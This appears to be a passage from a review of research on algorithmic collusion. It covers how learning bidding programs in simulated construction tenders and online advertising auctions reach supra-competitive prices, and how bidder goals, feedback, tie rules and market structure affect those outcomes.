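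Owners might also choose differently if they expected their managers to collude. Lambertini and Trombetta assume that managers collude if they have equal bonuses and are patient enough, and compete if their bonuses are unequal. Owners then do best to offer no bonus, even if they choose contracts independently. In the numerical example, each firm earns 450 when managers collude without a bonus, but only 432 when they collude with a bonus of 12. This suggests that if collusion were likely, owners would prefer the profit goal, which is also the goal that makes collusion possible in tenders.

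These effects depend on the rival knowing about the contract. B's manager cuts production only because they expect A's manager to be aggressive. Lambertini and Trombetta cite a proof by Michael Katz that secret contracts would have no effect. Fershtman and Judd expect managers to work out each other's incentives through repeated play. A learning program might do something similar by adjusting to the bids it observes, even without information about its rival's goal.

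Recent work applies the idea of delegation to software. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) treats a firm's choice of how fast its pricing algorithm learns as a strategic commitment, much like the choice of a manager's contract. In online advertising, *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) finds that advertisers can gain by misreporting their budgets or cost targets to the programs that bid for them.

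### When the number of wins can change

The argument about bidders that maximize wins assumes a fixed number of wins, which does not hold when the buyer has a fixed budget. If a highway agency has 11,110 to spend on repairs, it can award 110 contracts at 101 each but only 101 contracts at 110 each. Two bidders that maximize wins then share an interest in low bids, so high bids are no easier to sustain.

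Bidders that care about revenue, by contrast, can gain from colluding. Suppose that in Lee and Turner's model, two firms of equal quality sell moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and their managers care only about revenue. Under the model's formulas, they charge 1/3 when they compete and 1/2 when they collude. Competition pushes the price so low that both firms would earn more revenue if they both charged more.

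Limited budgets can also give bidders that maximize wins a reason to collude. Suppose two advertisers each have 50 to spend and want as many advertising slots as possible. There are 20 slots, and the seller accepts any price from 5 upwards. If the advertisers bid the price up to 10, each can afford five slots and the other ten go unsold. If they keep the price at 5, each gets ten. Colluding therefore wins each advertiser five more slots, which it would lose if they went back to competing.

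### Advertisers with return targets

Many real advertisers have goals of this kind. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes automated bidders that turn an advertiser's general goal into a bid for each slot. A profit-seeking bidder maximises value minus payment. A value-maximising bidder maximises total value, such as clicks or purchases, within constraints such as a budget or a return target, which requires total value to be at least τ times total spending. According to the survey, value maximisation suits advertisers who find it difficult to put a monetary value on a click.

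For example, two slots might each be worth 10 to an advertiser, with one costing 4 and the other 15. A profit-seeker buys only the first and makes 6. A value-maximiser with τ = 1 buys both, because their total value of 20 covers their total cost of 19. The surplus of 6 on the first slot offsets the loss of 5 on the second.

Aggarwal and colleagues also define a hybrid goal, value minus λ times payment, where λ lies between 0 and 1. This goal is profit when λ = 1 and value alone when λ = 0. Between those two values, λ has an effect like that of the bonus for winning. With λ = 0.5, for example, an advertiser that values a slot at 10 bids like a profit-seeker that values it at 20.

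If every slot has the same value, a value-maximiser tries to win as many slots as it can within a spending limit. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that several value-maximisers can gain by coordinating in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the paper's scheme, the coalition member that values the slot most bids for it, and the other members bid zero.

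Suppose two coalition members value a slot at 10 and 9, and the highest outside bid is 3. The winner pays at least 9 if both members bid at least their values, but only 3 if the second member stays out. The coalition gets the slot either way, but the saving puts the winner further above its return target, so it can overpay to win a later auction that would otherwise have gone to an outsider.

Guan and colleagues prove that for a broad class of learning algorithms, this scheme never lowers the coalition's total value in the long run. For any algorithm that bids at least its value, the scheme also improves each member's margin of value over payment under two conditions. Members must draw their values from the same distribution, and the coalition's two highest values must be high enough relative to outside bids. Four members with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, facing an outside bid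 drawn the same way, meet both conditions.

In a simulation with a two-member coalition and 4,000 auctions, coordination raised the coalition's value per auction only from 0.643 to 0.666. Its value minus payments rose much more, from −0.011 to 0.220. With four members and prices from a Chinese advertising dataset, total value rose from 0.620 to 0.928. That larger gain is weak evidence about real advertisers, because the dataset contains only winning prices and no bidder identities. Guan and colleagues drew the members' values at random from those prices and scaled up the outside bids by a random factor.

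The coordination here is explicit. A central planner, such as an agency that manages several advertisers' accounts, must know every member's value and tell members with lower values to stay out. Separate bidders coordinating tacitly would have to recognise when a rival values a slot more and give it up without instructions. Guan and colleagues do not examine whether a member would obey if it could secretly bid on its own, or what happens if bidders outside the group also learn.

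## Simulated construction and procurement tenders

Most of the evidence on bidding programs that learn in construction tenders comes from three papers by a group at Seoul National University. In *Uncovering Potential Collusive Behavior of AI Bidders in Future Construction Bidding Market*, Heo, Park and Ahn (2023) gave Q-learning bidders notices of public projects from the Washington State Department of Transportation. The bidders competed repeatedly and set each price based on earlier tenders. They gradually learned to keep their bids above those of human bidders.

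That comparison doesn't show that the programs bid above the competitive level. Human contractors may underestimate the cost of a job, or bid low because they need the work. A program that did neither would bid higher than they do, even in a single tender.

The claims about frequent interaction and goals come from *Potential AI-Driven Algorithmic Collusion and Influential Factors in Construction Bidding*, the 2024 journal paper by the same researchers. The two goals match two common strategies in the industry, bidding low to win more often and bidding high to earn more from each win. The group describes these strategies in a later paper, *Large Language Models in Construction Bidding* (Heo, Park and Ahn, 2025).

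In *Algorithmic Collusion in Construction Bidding*, Heo, Ahn and colleagues (2025) varied the market conditions and how the buyer evaluates bids. Prices rose above the competitive level in every market scenario, while the evaluation method affected how quickly collusion developed and how stable it was. They say regulators should pay particular attention to tenders with few bidders and a focus on price.

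The public abstracts of these three papers give the direction of each effect but not its size. They also omit the permitted markups, the number of rounds and the discount factor.

Surprisingly, the programs in the 2025 paper coordinated even with a new opponent. Two programs that had each learned to retaliate might deter each other even if they had not trained together. But two programs that had each learned to bid 110 whatever happened would also appear to coordinate. Changing opponents after training also differs from changing them during training, when a program that rarely meets the same opponent twice has little chance to learn retaliation.

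The group's view of new opponents is mixed. In the language-model paper, Heo and colleagues warn that a new entrant with a different strategy could make a Q-learner's training obsolete. This can be true even if coordination sometimes survives a change of opponent, provided it does so only when the newcomer learned in a similar way.

### Three simulations with more detail

Other simulations describe their settings more fully, so it is easier to see what drives their results. Tai applies Q-learning to sellers in a procurement auction. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) reduces a public tender to a choice between two prices. It tests six kinds of agent and reports results for five. *Learning to Collude Tacitly on Production Levels by Oligopolistic Agents* (Kimbrough and Murphy, 2009) simulates firms that choose how much to produce. It has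 no tenders, but it includes the most direct test of what happens when the firms' goal changes.

| | Tai | Sadoune and colleagues | Kimbrough and Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each firm chooses | One of seven bids | A fair price or a high price | A quantity |
| What it knows about the past | All bids in the last round | Running averages, or only its own payoffs | Its own results since its last adjustment |
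| What happens when bids are equal | Equal split | Split by market power | Not applicable |
| Firms | 2 or 3, identical | 2 or 5, equal or unequal | 2 to 10, identical in the main tests |
| Typical result | Bids well above the competitive level | Mostly fair or mixed prices, with one exception | One-round equilibrium if each firm seeks its own profit |

### Why bids rise with more rounds

In the first of Tai's runs, two sellers with a cost of zero ended up bidding about 2/3, four times the competitive bid of 1/6. Over 100 runs, the average final bid was 0.6, and even the fifth percentile was 0.5. The buyer pays the lower bid, which was about three times the competitive price, corresponding to a profit gain Δ of about 0.4.

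Some of this rise could occur without either seller learning anything about the other. Both start by bidding at random, so the average bid is 0.5, but the lower of the two averages only 0.31. Even if both sellers had already settled on bidding 2/3 whenever they weren't exploring, the price would still climb from 0.31 to 0.67 as exploration died out.

The same could be true of the 2024 construction paper, where "frequent interactions" means previous competitions. An experimenter could check this by turning off exploration at several stages of training and comparing the bids.

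Tai does find a hint of retaliation. In the first run, one seller's final table has it bid 1/6 if it bid 2/3 in the last round and the rival undercut it at 1/2. This resembles the temporary punishment that theory requires of bidders that still explore, but Tai calls the evidence "only suggestive". It comes from one run, and Tai does not force a seller to undercut to see what follows.

A rule in a finished table can also be left over from early training. Tai estimates that random exploration visits each cell about 408 times, but that figure is 20,000 random bids divided by the 49 possible situations. Each situation has seven possible bids, so the table has 343 cells, and each receives about 58 random visits on average. Most of these visits happen early, when the rival is also bidding largely at random and its response is a poor guide to how it will behave later.

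### Adding bidders

With a third seller, the average final bid in Tai's auction falls from 0.6 to about 0.33, which is still twice the competitive level. This is not a one-round equilibrium, because three sellers who all bid 1/3 earn 1/9 each, and one that cut its bid to 1/6 would earn 1/6.

The condition on δ from the theory of repeated tenders does not explain the fall. In Tai's auction, two sellers need a δ of at least 0.44 to sustain the maximum bid of 1, and three need at least 0.64. Tai's δ is 0.95, so three sellers could in principle sustain the maximum bid too.

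How the programs learn may be a better explanation. When every seller bids the maximum, undercutting raises a seller's immediate profit by 67 per cent with one rival and by 150 per cent with two, so the benefit is easier to discover with two. The programs also have more to learn with three sellers. If each table records all three previous bids, it has 2,401 entries instead of 343, and each entry receives only about eight random visits. Tai keeps the number of rounds at 100,000, so some of the difference between two and three sellers could reflect less training per entry. Longer runs with three sellers would show how much of the difference this explains.

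Real tenders often have very few bidders. Currier studies nearly all US state highway auctions from 2002 to 2024 and finds that a third of awards had only one or two bidders and that an additional bidder lowers prices by 10 per cent. Tai's average bid falls by 44 per cent, but the two figures are not comparable because Tai's sellers have no costs, so their whole price is markup.

### Bidders that cannot see an undercut

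Sadoune and colleagues' findings are more reassuring than Tai's. They find that awarding contracts to the lowest bidder is generally resilient to tacit coordination unless someone deliberately sets it up.

In the game, each bidder chooses either a fair price or a high price, which is the fair price multiplied by a factor α between 1 and 2. If everyone chooses the high price, they share the contract at that price. If anyone chooses the fair price, those who chose the high price get nothing. For equal bidders this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by choosing the fair price whatever the others do, but all would earn more if they all chose the high price than if they all chose the fair one.

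The table shows how often each outcome occurred among equal bidders by the end of training.

| Learning method | Two bidders: both fair | Two bidders: both high | Two bidders: one of each | Five bidders: all high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72% | 4% | 24% | 1% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 70% | 3% | 27% | 1% |
| Policy gradient (MAPPO) | 52% | 10% | 38% | 1% |
| Deep Q-network (D3QN) | 37% | 16% | 47% | 2% |
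| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | 40% | 58% | 2% | 43% |

Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and UCB are bandit algorithms, which estimate the average reward from each price and do not otherwise take the last round into account. The other two use neural networks that take a description of the market as input.

Random exploration can explain the epsilon-greedy result without coordination. At the listed exploration rate of 0.3, a bidder that always prefers the fair price still picks the high one 15 per cent of the time. Two such bidders would both choose the fair price in 72 per cent of rounds and both choose the high price in 2 per cent, which is very close to the simulated figures. The deep Q-networks' figures are similarly close to what two bidders would produce if each independently picked the fair price 61 per cent of the time.

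Sadoune and colleagues suggest that the mixed outcomes could be a form of rotation, with bidders taking turns to win. But the winner in those rounds still charges the fair price, so equal bidders who took turns would earn no more on average than if they all chose the fair price every time.

None of these programs had a practical way to learn retaliation. The bandits keep no record of the last round. The neural networks take as input how often each bidder has chosen each price since the start, along with average payoffs and market power. After 10,000 rounds, a single undercut changes these frequencies by at most 0.0001, so the networks can hardly detect whether a rival has just undercut them, whereas Tai's sellers observe the last round exactly.

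The simulation is therefore good evidence that these learners rarely settle on high prices by accident, at least when each makes its own random choices. It is much weaker evidence about programs that can see and respond to a rival's lower bid, as a contractor could wherever the buyer publishes the bids.

### Bidders that move in step

UCB is the exception in the table, although it has no more memory than the other bandits. It adds a bonus to each price's average payoff, with a larger bonus for prices it has tried less often, and picks the price with the higher total. The rule is not random, so two equal bidders that both use it make the same choice in 98 per cent of rounds.

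Each bidder therefore learns what it earns when both choose the high price and when both choose the fair price, but almost never learns what it would earn by undercutting. The high price looks better, so both move towards it. Sadoune and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing trend. No threat sustains it, and a bidder that undercut more often on its own would soon find undercutting profitable.

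Differences between bidders can make tacit collusion less common. With five bidders of unequal market power, UCB bidders all chose the high price in only 8 per cent of rounds, compared with 43 per cent for five equal bidders. Unequal bidders earn different amounts from the same outcome, so they probably switch prices at different times and then learn how much they can earn by undercutting.

Weaker bidders in this game also have more to gain from undercutting. Suppose three bidders have market power of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Undercutting the other two raises a weak bidder's payoff from 0.19α to 0.75, and the strong bidder's from 0.25α to 0.5. A sufficiently dominant bidder would earn less by undercutting than by sharing the contract at the high price.

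Kimbrough and Murphy describe an earlier model by Huck and colleagues in which moving in step also raises profits. Two firms that adjust their output at the same time, in equal steps, end up moving in the same direction and reach the monopoly outcome, but they reach the one-round equilibrium if they take turns.

### Changing what each firm tries to maximise

The simulated firms in Kimbrough and Murphy's model follow a rule called probe and adjust. Each firm has a base quantity and produces a random amount slightly above or below it in every round. After 30 rounds, it compares its average result when it produced more with its average result when it produced less, and moves the base a small step in the better direction. It keeps no record of what its rival did.

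In the main experiment, two firms have no costs, and the market price is 400 minus twice their total output. The one-round equilibrium has a total output of 133.3, while a monopolist would produce 100. Kimbrough and Murphy varied how much weight each firm gave to the market's average profit rather than its own. The table compares the simulated output with the one-round equilibrium for each goal.

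| Weight on market profit | One-round equilibrium for that goal | Simulated total output | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own profit only) | 133.3 | 133.4 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 131.0 | 131.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 120.0 | 120.8 | 0.60 |
| 1 (market profit only) | 100.0 | 100.1 | 0.99 |

The firms thus learn the behavior that theory predicts for a single round of their assigned game. When each seeks its own profit, they do not collude, even after thousands of rounds against the same rival. Ten firms do not collude either, and their total output averages 182.1, compared with an equilibrium of 181.8. When two firms both seek market profit, they reach the monopoly outcome without any threat of punishment, because their owners have in effect told them to.

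The cooperative goal is easy to exploit. If one firm seeks market profit and the other seeks its own profit, total output still settles at 100, but the selfish firm produces all of it. Kimbrough and Murphy also test a more defensive rule, under which a firm raises output if its share falls too low and otherwise seeks market profit. Two firms with this rule produce about 100 in total and share the market evenly. When a firm with this rule faces a selfish rival, total output returns to about 133, and the defensive firm earns only 2 per cent less than its rival.

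This rule resembles retaliation, but Kimbrough and Murphy wrote it into the program. Their results show that low output can persist once firms respond to each other, but not whether a profit-seeking learner would develop that response on its own.

A poor learning rule can also produce results that look like collusion. When the firms adjusted after every round instead of every 30, they no longer had two results to compare, and output moved at random. It averaged 87 over five runs, even lower than the monopoly level, but individual runs ranged from 23 to 171.

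### What could explain the difference between profit and wins

None of these three simulations compares bidders that seek profit with bidders that seek the most wins. The theory of constant-sum contests predicts that bidders seeking wins will undercut each other, but several features of a simulation could also make their markups lower than those of profit-seekers, even if the profit-seekers never learned to retaliate.

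The set of permitted markups in a simulated tender affects whether undercutting is profitable. When two bidders split tied tenders equally, undercutting raises immediate profit only if the next lower markup is more than half the current one. Suppose contractors may choose only markups of 2, 5 or 10 per cent on a cost of 100. If both choose 10 per cent, each earns 5 on average, and a contractor that cuts to 5 per cent still earns 5. If both choose 5 per cent, each earns 2.5 on average, and cutting to 2 per cent would lower this to 2. Profit-seekers could therefore stay at either level without any threat of retaliation. A contractor that counts wins would still double its expected score by undercutting at either level.

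If the permitted markups were this far apart, a profit goal would support high bids and a win-count goal would not, which is the pattern the 2024 construction paper reports. This explanation would not hold if the steps between markups were finer. Tai's grid is fine enough that undercutting is profitable at every bid above 1/3.

The definition of the payoff has a similar effect in the game of Sadoune and colleagues, who do not deduct costs from the bid. Suppose the fair price is 101 and the high price is 110. Two bidders each receive 50.5 if both bid the fair price and 55 if both bid the high price, while a bidder that undercuts alone receives 101. They would need a discount factor δ of at least 0.91 to sustain the high price. If each contract costs 100 to carry out, however, each bidder earns a profit of 0.5 at the fair price and 5 at the high price, while undercutting alone earns 1. There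 is then no dilemma, because undercutting earns less than sharing the high price.

If the fair price mostly covers costs, as in the running example, the bidders in the game are effectively maximising revenue. This goal lies between maximising profit and maximising wins, which may be one reason coordination was rare.

The rule for breaking ties can also affect bidding. Tai splits the contract when bids are equal, while the tender model in *Large Language Models in Construction Bidding* picks a winner at random. The expected profit is the same, but a learning program updates its estimates from the actual result. Suppose two contractors both bid 103, and one of them is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of zero. Its estimates start at the correct values, 1.5 for a tie and 2 for a bid of 102. Each tie pays either 3 or 0, so four wins in a row would raise its estimate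 for a tie to 2.02, and it would stop undercutting for a while.

A win-counter in the same position values a tie at 0.5 and an undercut at 1, and no run of luck can raise the value of a tie above 1. Random ties could therefore keep profit-seekers slightly above the competitive level without affecting win-counters. Random ties could not easily explain very high bids, because at 110 the profit-seeker would need 16 lucky draws in a row.

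Changing the markup grid and the tie rule, while keeping the two goals of profit and wins, would test both explanations. If profit-seeking agents still bid high when the markup steps are fine and ties are split evenly, it becomes more plausible that they have learned to respond to undercutting.

### Programs designed to win more often

Some construction researchers have built bidding tools designed to win more projects. *A Simulation Model for Optimal Bidding Decisions*, presented at a 2021 conference, uses a version of Roth-Erev learning, a method that makes an action more likely after it has paid off. In tests based on 503 US public transportation projects, the tool raised contractors' win rate from 36.98 to 68.59 per cent and also benefited project owners. Assaad et al. (2021), in *Comparing the Impact of Learning in Bidding Decision-Making Processes*, likewise offer contractors a framework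 for choosing bids.

Such tools show that the win-count goal has practical relevance. But a contractor can win 68.59 per cent of the time only while its rivals win less often, and if they adopted the same tool, everyone would probably bid lower. This would fit the 2024 finding that a win-count goal hinders collusion, although the reported improvement doesn't show what happens when all contractors use the tool.

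### From Q-learning to language models

Q-learning needs far more rounds than real tenders can provide. Heo and colleagues consider about 100 bids a year typical for a contractor, and at that rate each of Tai's runs would take 1,000 years. Tai suggests that more advanced algorithms may learn faster.

The Seoul group has since turned to language models, which need far less practice. Heo, Ahn and Park (2025) report in *Tacit Collusion by LLM Agents in Construction Bidding* that these bidders also often reach supra-competitive prices.

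## Simulated online advertising auctions

Online advertising comes much closer than construction to providing as many rounds as a Q-learning bidder needs. When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions its ad space in a fraction of a second, and software places all the bids. The bidders here are buyers, so collusion lowers their bids.

Banchio and Skrzypacz simulate two Q-learning buyers who each value an advertising slot at 1. The buyers can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and each wins half the ties. If they met only once, both would bid 0.95. In the first-price format, both bidding 0.90 is also a weak equilibrium, like 102 in the running example. Each experiment consists of a million auctions between the pair, and Banchio and Skrzypacz run 1,000 experiments for each format.

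In second-price auctions, the buyers ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, they ended up at many different bids, and the seller's revenue averaged only 0.24, which corresponds to a profit gain Δ of about 0.79. Runs of 10 million and 100 million auctions gave nearly identical results, so the additional auctions had little effect on the low bids.

These programs cannot retaliate in the way the theory of repeated tenders requires. Each keeps a single row of 19 entries, one per bid, instead of a row for every past pair of bids. In the first-price auction, it learns only whether it has won.

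### How the pair returns to a low bid

The discount factor δ is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.05. If both programs bid 0.30 for a long time, each earns 0.35 per auction on average, and its entry for 0.30 settles near 35. At 0.35 the corresponding figure is 32.5. A typical cycle in the first-price auction then looks like this:

1. Program A tries 0.35 at random and wins outright, which earns it 0.65. After enough such trials, 0.35 becomes its preferred bid.
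2. Program B still bids 0.30 and now loses every time. Each loss lowers its entry for 0.30 by only 0.05 per cent, so the entry needs about 150 losses to fall from 35 to 32.5. Once some other bid looks better, B starts to search.
3. B may jump to 0.60 and win, in which case A starts losing and searches too. But whichever program is winning earns more if it shades its bid down to one step above its rival's. This keeps bids low while the two are out of step.
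4. Eventually both bid the same amount again, say 0.35. Each now wins half the auctions, and its entry for 0.35 drifts down towards 32.5. The entry for 0.30 is out of date, because a program revises only the entry for the bid it has just made, and it may still be above 32.5. Both programs are then drawn back to 0.30. With some luck they return at about the same time and find that it pays.

In a second-price auction, the winner has no reason to lower its bid, because it pays its rival's bid and so pays the same whether it wins with 0.35 or 0.95. The loser has to try higher bids to win anything, so the two programs' bids next meet at a higher level.

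Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether the low bids were due to a lack of practice. Under the main settings, each program makes only about 125 random bids in the whole run, nearly all in the first 25,000 auctions, although high starting entries also make it try every bid early on. In a run of 100 million auctions in which the programs never stopped exploring, they still spent most of their time at low bids in the first-price format, but they kept moving among several levels instead of settling on one.

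### Tests of other explanations

In the second-price auction, bidding 0.95 is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the programs may bid competitively there just because such a bid is easy to find. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz made the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids, so that no single bid was best whatever the rival did. The programs still bid competitively when most of the weight was on the losing bid, and low bids became gradually more common as the weight moved to the winning bid.

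Profitable overbids are harder to find in a first-price auction, but this probably does not explain why bids stay lower there. When both bidders bid 0.35, any higher bid raises a bidder's profit in the second-price format, but only bids up to 0.65 do so in the first-price format. Restricting random trials to one step up or down removed most of this difference but hardly changed the results. A failure to discover low bids does not explain the second-price results either. When Banchio and Skrzypacz started both programs at 0.40 with plenty of exploration, the second-price pair climbed back to the competitive level while the first-price pair stayed low.

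Finally, they added an artificial pull towards lower bids to the exploration rule, and second-price auctions then also ended below the competitive level. This fits the proposed mechanism but is weaker evidence than the other tests, since a strong enough downward pull might lower bids whatever the original cause.

### Reserve prices and extra bidders

The programs would have earned the most if both had bid 0.05, but they rarely settled on that bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute this to early learning. Against a rival that bids at random, 0.05 hardly ever wins, so a program soon stops choosing it. When the researchers added useless bids between −0.3 and 0, a bid of 0.05 won almost 30 per cent of the time against random bidding, and pairs settled on it more often. Options that no program ends up choosing can therefore affect the final price.

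A reserve price works in a similar way. With a reserve of 0.2, first-price bids could no longer settle below that level, and the distribution shifted upwards. But bidding below the reserve became a harmless way to sit out, which made it easier for the pair to settle on the lowest bid the seller would accept. The reserve limits the seller's losses but does not make the bidders compete.

A third learning bidder made first-price auctions more competitive at a δ of 0.99, but low bids returned when Banchio and Skrzypacz raised δ to 0.999. A mechanical explanation is that a higher δ makes a program slower to abandon a losing bid. Each loss lowers the entry for the preferred bid by 0.05 per cent at a δ of 0.99, but by only 0.005 per cent at 0.999. The theory of threats does not explain the change, because 0.99 is already above the δ of about 0.66 that three bidders on this grid need to sustain the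 lowest bid. A high δ can thus favour collusive prices even among programs that cannot make threats.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also added a non-learning rival that bids at random between 0 and 1. The two learners would then maximize their joint profit by bidding 0.50, but they mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65. Their joint profit per auction is 0.24 at 0.60 and about 0.23 at 0.65, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so they keep most of the possible profit, although Banchio and Skrzypacz consider this a significant loss for the colluding pair.

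### Telling bidders the lowest winning bid

When Google moved its display advertising exchange from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019, it also began telling buyers the lowest bid that would have won. A program with this information can work out what every possible bid would have earned and revise all 19 entries at once.

Suppose both programs have moved from 0.30 to 0.35. Without the feedback, the entry for 0.30 would keep its old, high value. The feedback shows that 0.30 would have lost and 0.40 would have won outright, so each program lowers its entry for 0.30 and raises its entry for 0.40. Bids climb one step at a time to about 0.90, where another step brings no gain. In 500 simulations with this kind of updating, the low bids disappeared.

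The result depends on how programs use the feedback. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that a more sophisticated program could store recent bids and learn to rotate wins or punish an overbid. Disclosing the same feedback could then make collusion easier, as it does in the theory of repeated tenders.

### Varying many settings at once

Rawat tests whether findings like these hold across a wider range of settings, using factorial experiments, which change several settings together in a balanced pattern so that the effect of each can be averaged over the others. The first experiment varies ten settings of Q-learning bidders with a fixed value of 1, in 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions. Other experiments use values that differ from auction to auction and two other learning methods, LinUCB and Thompson sampling, which estimate the payoff of each bid from information such as the bidder's own value. The last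 two experiments use pacing programs, which raise or lower their bids to spread a budget over time.

| Bidding program | Strongest influence on revenue | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | First-price difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed value | Number of bidders | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% |
| Q-learning, varying values | Number of bidders | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% |
| LinUCB | Number of bidders | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% |
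| Thompson sampling | Number of bidders | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% |
| Pacing, multiplicative rule | Size of budget | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% |
| Pacing, feedback controller | Size of budget | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% |

Revenue is per auction in the first four rows and per 1,000 auctions in the last two.

Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21 per cent of its average in the first experiment and by 57 per cent with LinUCB. Rawat concludes that market structure matters far more than how the programs are tuned. But the discount factor δ, which Rawat counts among the minor tuning settings, had the second-largest effect in the first experiment. Raising δ from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by about 0.15 with two bidders but only by about 0.03 with four.

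The first row is the closest match to Banchio and Skrzypacz. With two bidders, a high δ and no feedback on other bids, the effects Rawat reports add up to a first-price disadvantage of only about 0.02, compared with 0.71 in the original simulation. Rawat's programs explore far more, each making tens of thousands of random bids in some settings, which may help them find profitable overbids.

The two studies also have different second-price benchmarks. Banchio and Skrzypacz excluded a bid of 1 so that the second-price auction has only one equilibrium. Rawat allows that bid, and if one bidder makes it, the other earns nothing whatever it does and may as well bid 0. The seller then earns nothing unless there is a reserve price. Second-price revenue can therefore be low in Rawat's simulation without any collusion.

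When bidders' values vary, Q-learners produce less revenue in first-price auctions, but the gap comes from auctions with four bidders. Rawat's estimated effects imply that with two bidders, revenue is about 0.4 in both formats, above the equilibrium value of 0.33. With four bidders, second-price revenue is about 0.57, close to the equilibrium value of 0.55, but first-price revenue is only about 0.46, so first-price bidders are bidding too little. Collusion should be easier with two bidders than with four, so it is not the obvious explanation for these low bids.

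Feedback also had a different effect in Rawat's first experiment, where programs that revised only the entry they had used brought the seller about 9 per cent more revenue than programs that revised every entry. Most of this difference came from second-price auctions, but the direction was the same in first-price auctions. This is evidence against winning-bid feedback as a general remedy. Letting programs condition their bids on the previous winning bid raised revenue slightly on average, which is evidence against the worry that memory of past bids will usually lower it.

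With the pacing programs, the ranking of the two formats reverses, and first-price auctions bring in more revenue. The programs scale their bids to their budgets by the same rule in both formats, so winners pay more when they pay their own bids. When budgets are tight, the programs spend about the same in either format. With the feedback controller, the first-price advantage appears mainly when budgets are loose. Rawat warns that tight budgets can produce low bids that look like collusion in the data but require the opposite remedy.

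### Bidders that maximise return on investment

Revenue in first-price auctions can also be low because of what the bidders are trying to maximise. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, a journal paper by Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, considers bidders that maximise return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid. Advertisers often give a fixed budget to a specialised firm and judge the firm by this ratio.

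An advertiser that values a slot at 1 and cuts its winning bid from 0.50 to 0.25 raises its profit from 0.50 to 0.75, an increase of half. Its return triples, from 100 to 300 per cent. A bidder with this goal is therefore more willing to risk losing for the sake of a low price. (A bidder that maximises total value and treats its return only as a minimum target has the opposite tendency and bids more.)

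In a second-price auction the goal makes no difference, because a bidder's own bid does not set the price it pays. Bidding its full value is best either way. In a first-price auction with two bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reserve price r, a return-maximiser with value v bids

v / (1 + ln(v/r))

in equilibrium. With r = 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.25, half of what a profit-maximiser would bid. The next table applies the paper's formulas to larger groups.

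| Bidders | Highest equilibrium bid, profit goal | Highest equilibrium bid, return goal | First-price revenue relative to second-price, return goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −45% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | −22% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −6% |

The two formats would bring in the same revenue if bidders maximised profit. The paper proves that return-maximisers bid less than profit-maximisers for a much broader class of value distributions. In numerical calculations, the revenue gap is smaller when only one of two bidders maximises its return.

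Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner then check whether learning programs reach this equilibrium. Three programs bid in 10 million auctions. Each program drew a new value in every auction and learned separately for each of 21 possible values. The programs approached the equilibrium bids with each of three common learning methods, and revenue was lower in the first-price auction. The simulation used three programs because, with two programs and bids in steps of 0.05, bidding the reserve price at every value is already an equilibrium. It therefore leaves out the two-bidder case, where collusion should be easiest.

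This explanation does not apply to construction. A contractor's return on a job is its profit divided by the cost of the work. Its bid does not change that cost, so the bid that maximises return on a given job also maximises profit.

### Learning or goals

A goal of maximising returns cannot explain what Banchio and Skrzypacz found, because their programs maximise profit. Return-maximisers, however, can bid low without re-coordination, because their low bids are an equilibrium of a single auction. An exchange that sees only falling revenue cannot tell whether the bidders' goal or re-coordination is the cause, but adding bidders should reduce the problem in both cases.

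An experimenter can test whether low bids depend on the details of how the programs learn by keeping the profit goal and changing the learning method. In the preprint of their paper, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced the low bids with two identical profit-seeking Q-learners. The low bids were not robust when the two Q-learners had different settings, and no collusion appeared when a Q-learner faced Thompson sampling or Exp3, a method that makes a bid more likely when it has been profitable.

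This suggests that programs must be alike, as well as share a goal, to re-coordinate. Exp3 may also avoid the out-of-date entries that the mechanism depends on. It divides each reward by the probability of choosing the bid that earned it, which gives an unbiased estimate of what every bid would have earned in that round. The program therefore gets a noisy version of Google's feedback without needing extra information from the auction. Bichler and colleagues also cite a proof by Deng and others that a class of algorithms including Exp3 reaches equilibrium in the fixed-value auction if at least two bidders share the highest value.

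The preprint concludes that algorithmic collusion is "an exception and not the rule". The more careful journal version says that the results do not make collusion unlikely in real advertising markets. This second reading is better because two advertisers could easily use the same software with the same settings.

An exchange could run its own test by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won, but only in a random half of its first-price auctions, with separate bidding programs in each half. Revenue should recover in the half with feedback if the low bids came from out-of-date estimates, but stay low in both halves if they came from a return goal. Google's 2019 switch cannot serve as this test because it introduced the new format and the feedback together.

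### From these simulations to real auctions

Re-coordination is most likely when the value is fixed, because the two programs face the same problem in every auction and a bid that was profitable once can be profitable again if both return to it. In real advertising, both the slots and the advertisers competing for them vary. In simulations with varying values, the return-maximising programs approached equilibrium and pairs of Rawat's Q-learners paid more than the equilibrium amount, but those simulations also differed from the original in other ways. Banchio and Skrzypacz list unequal and changing values among the open questions.

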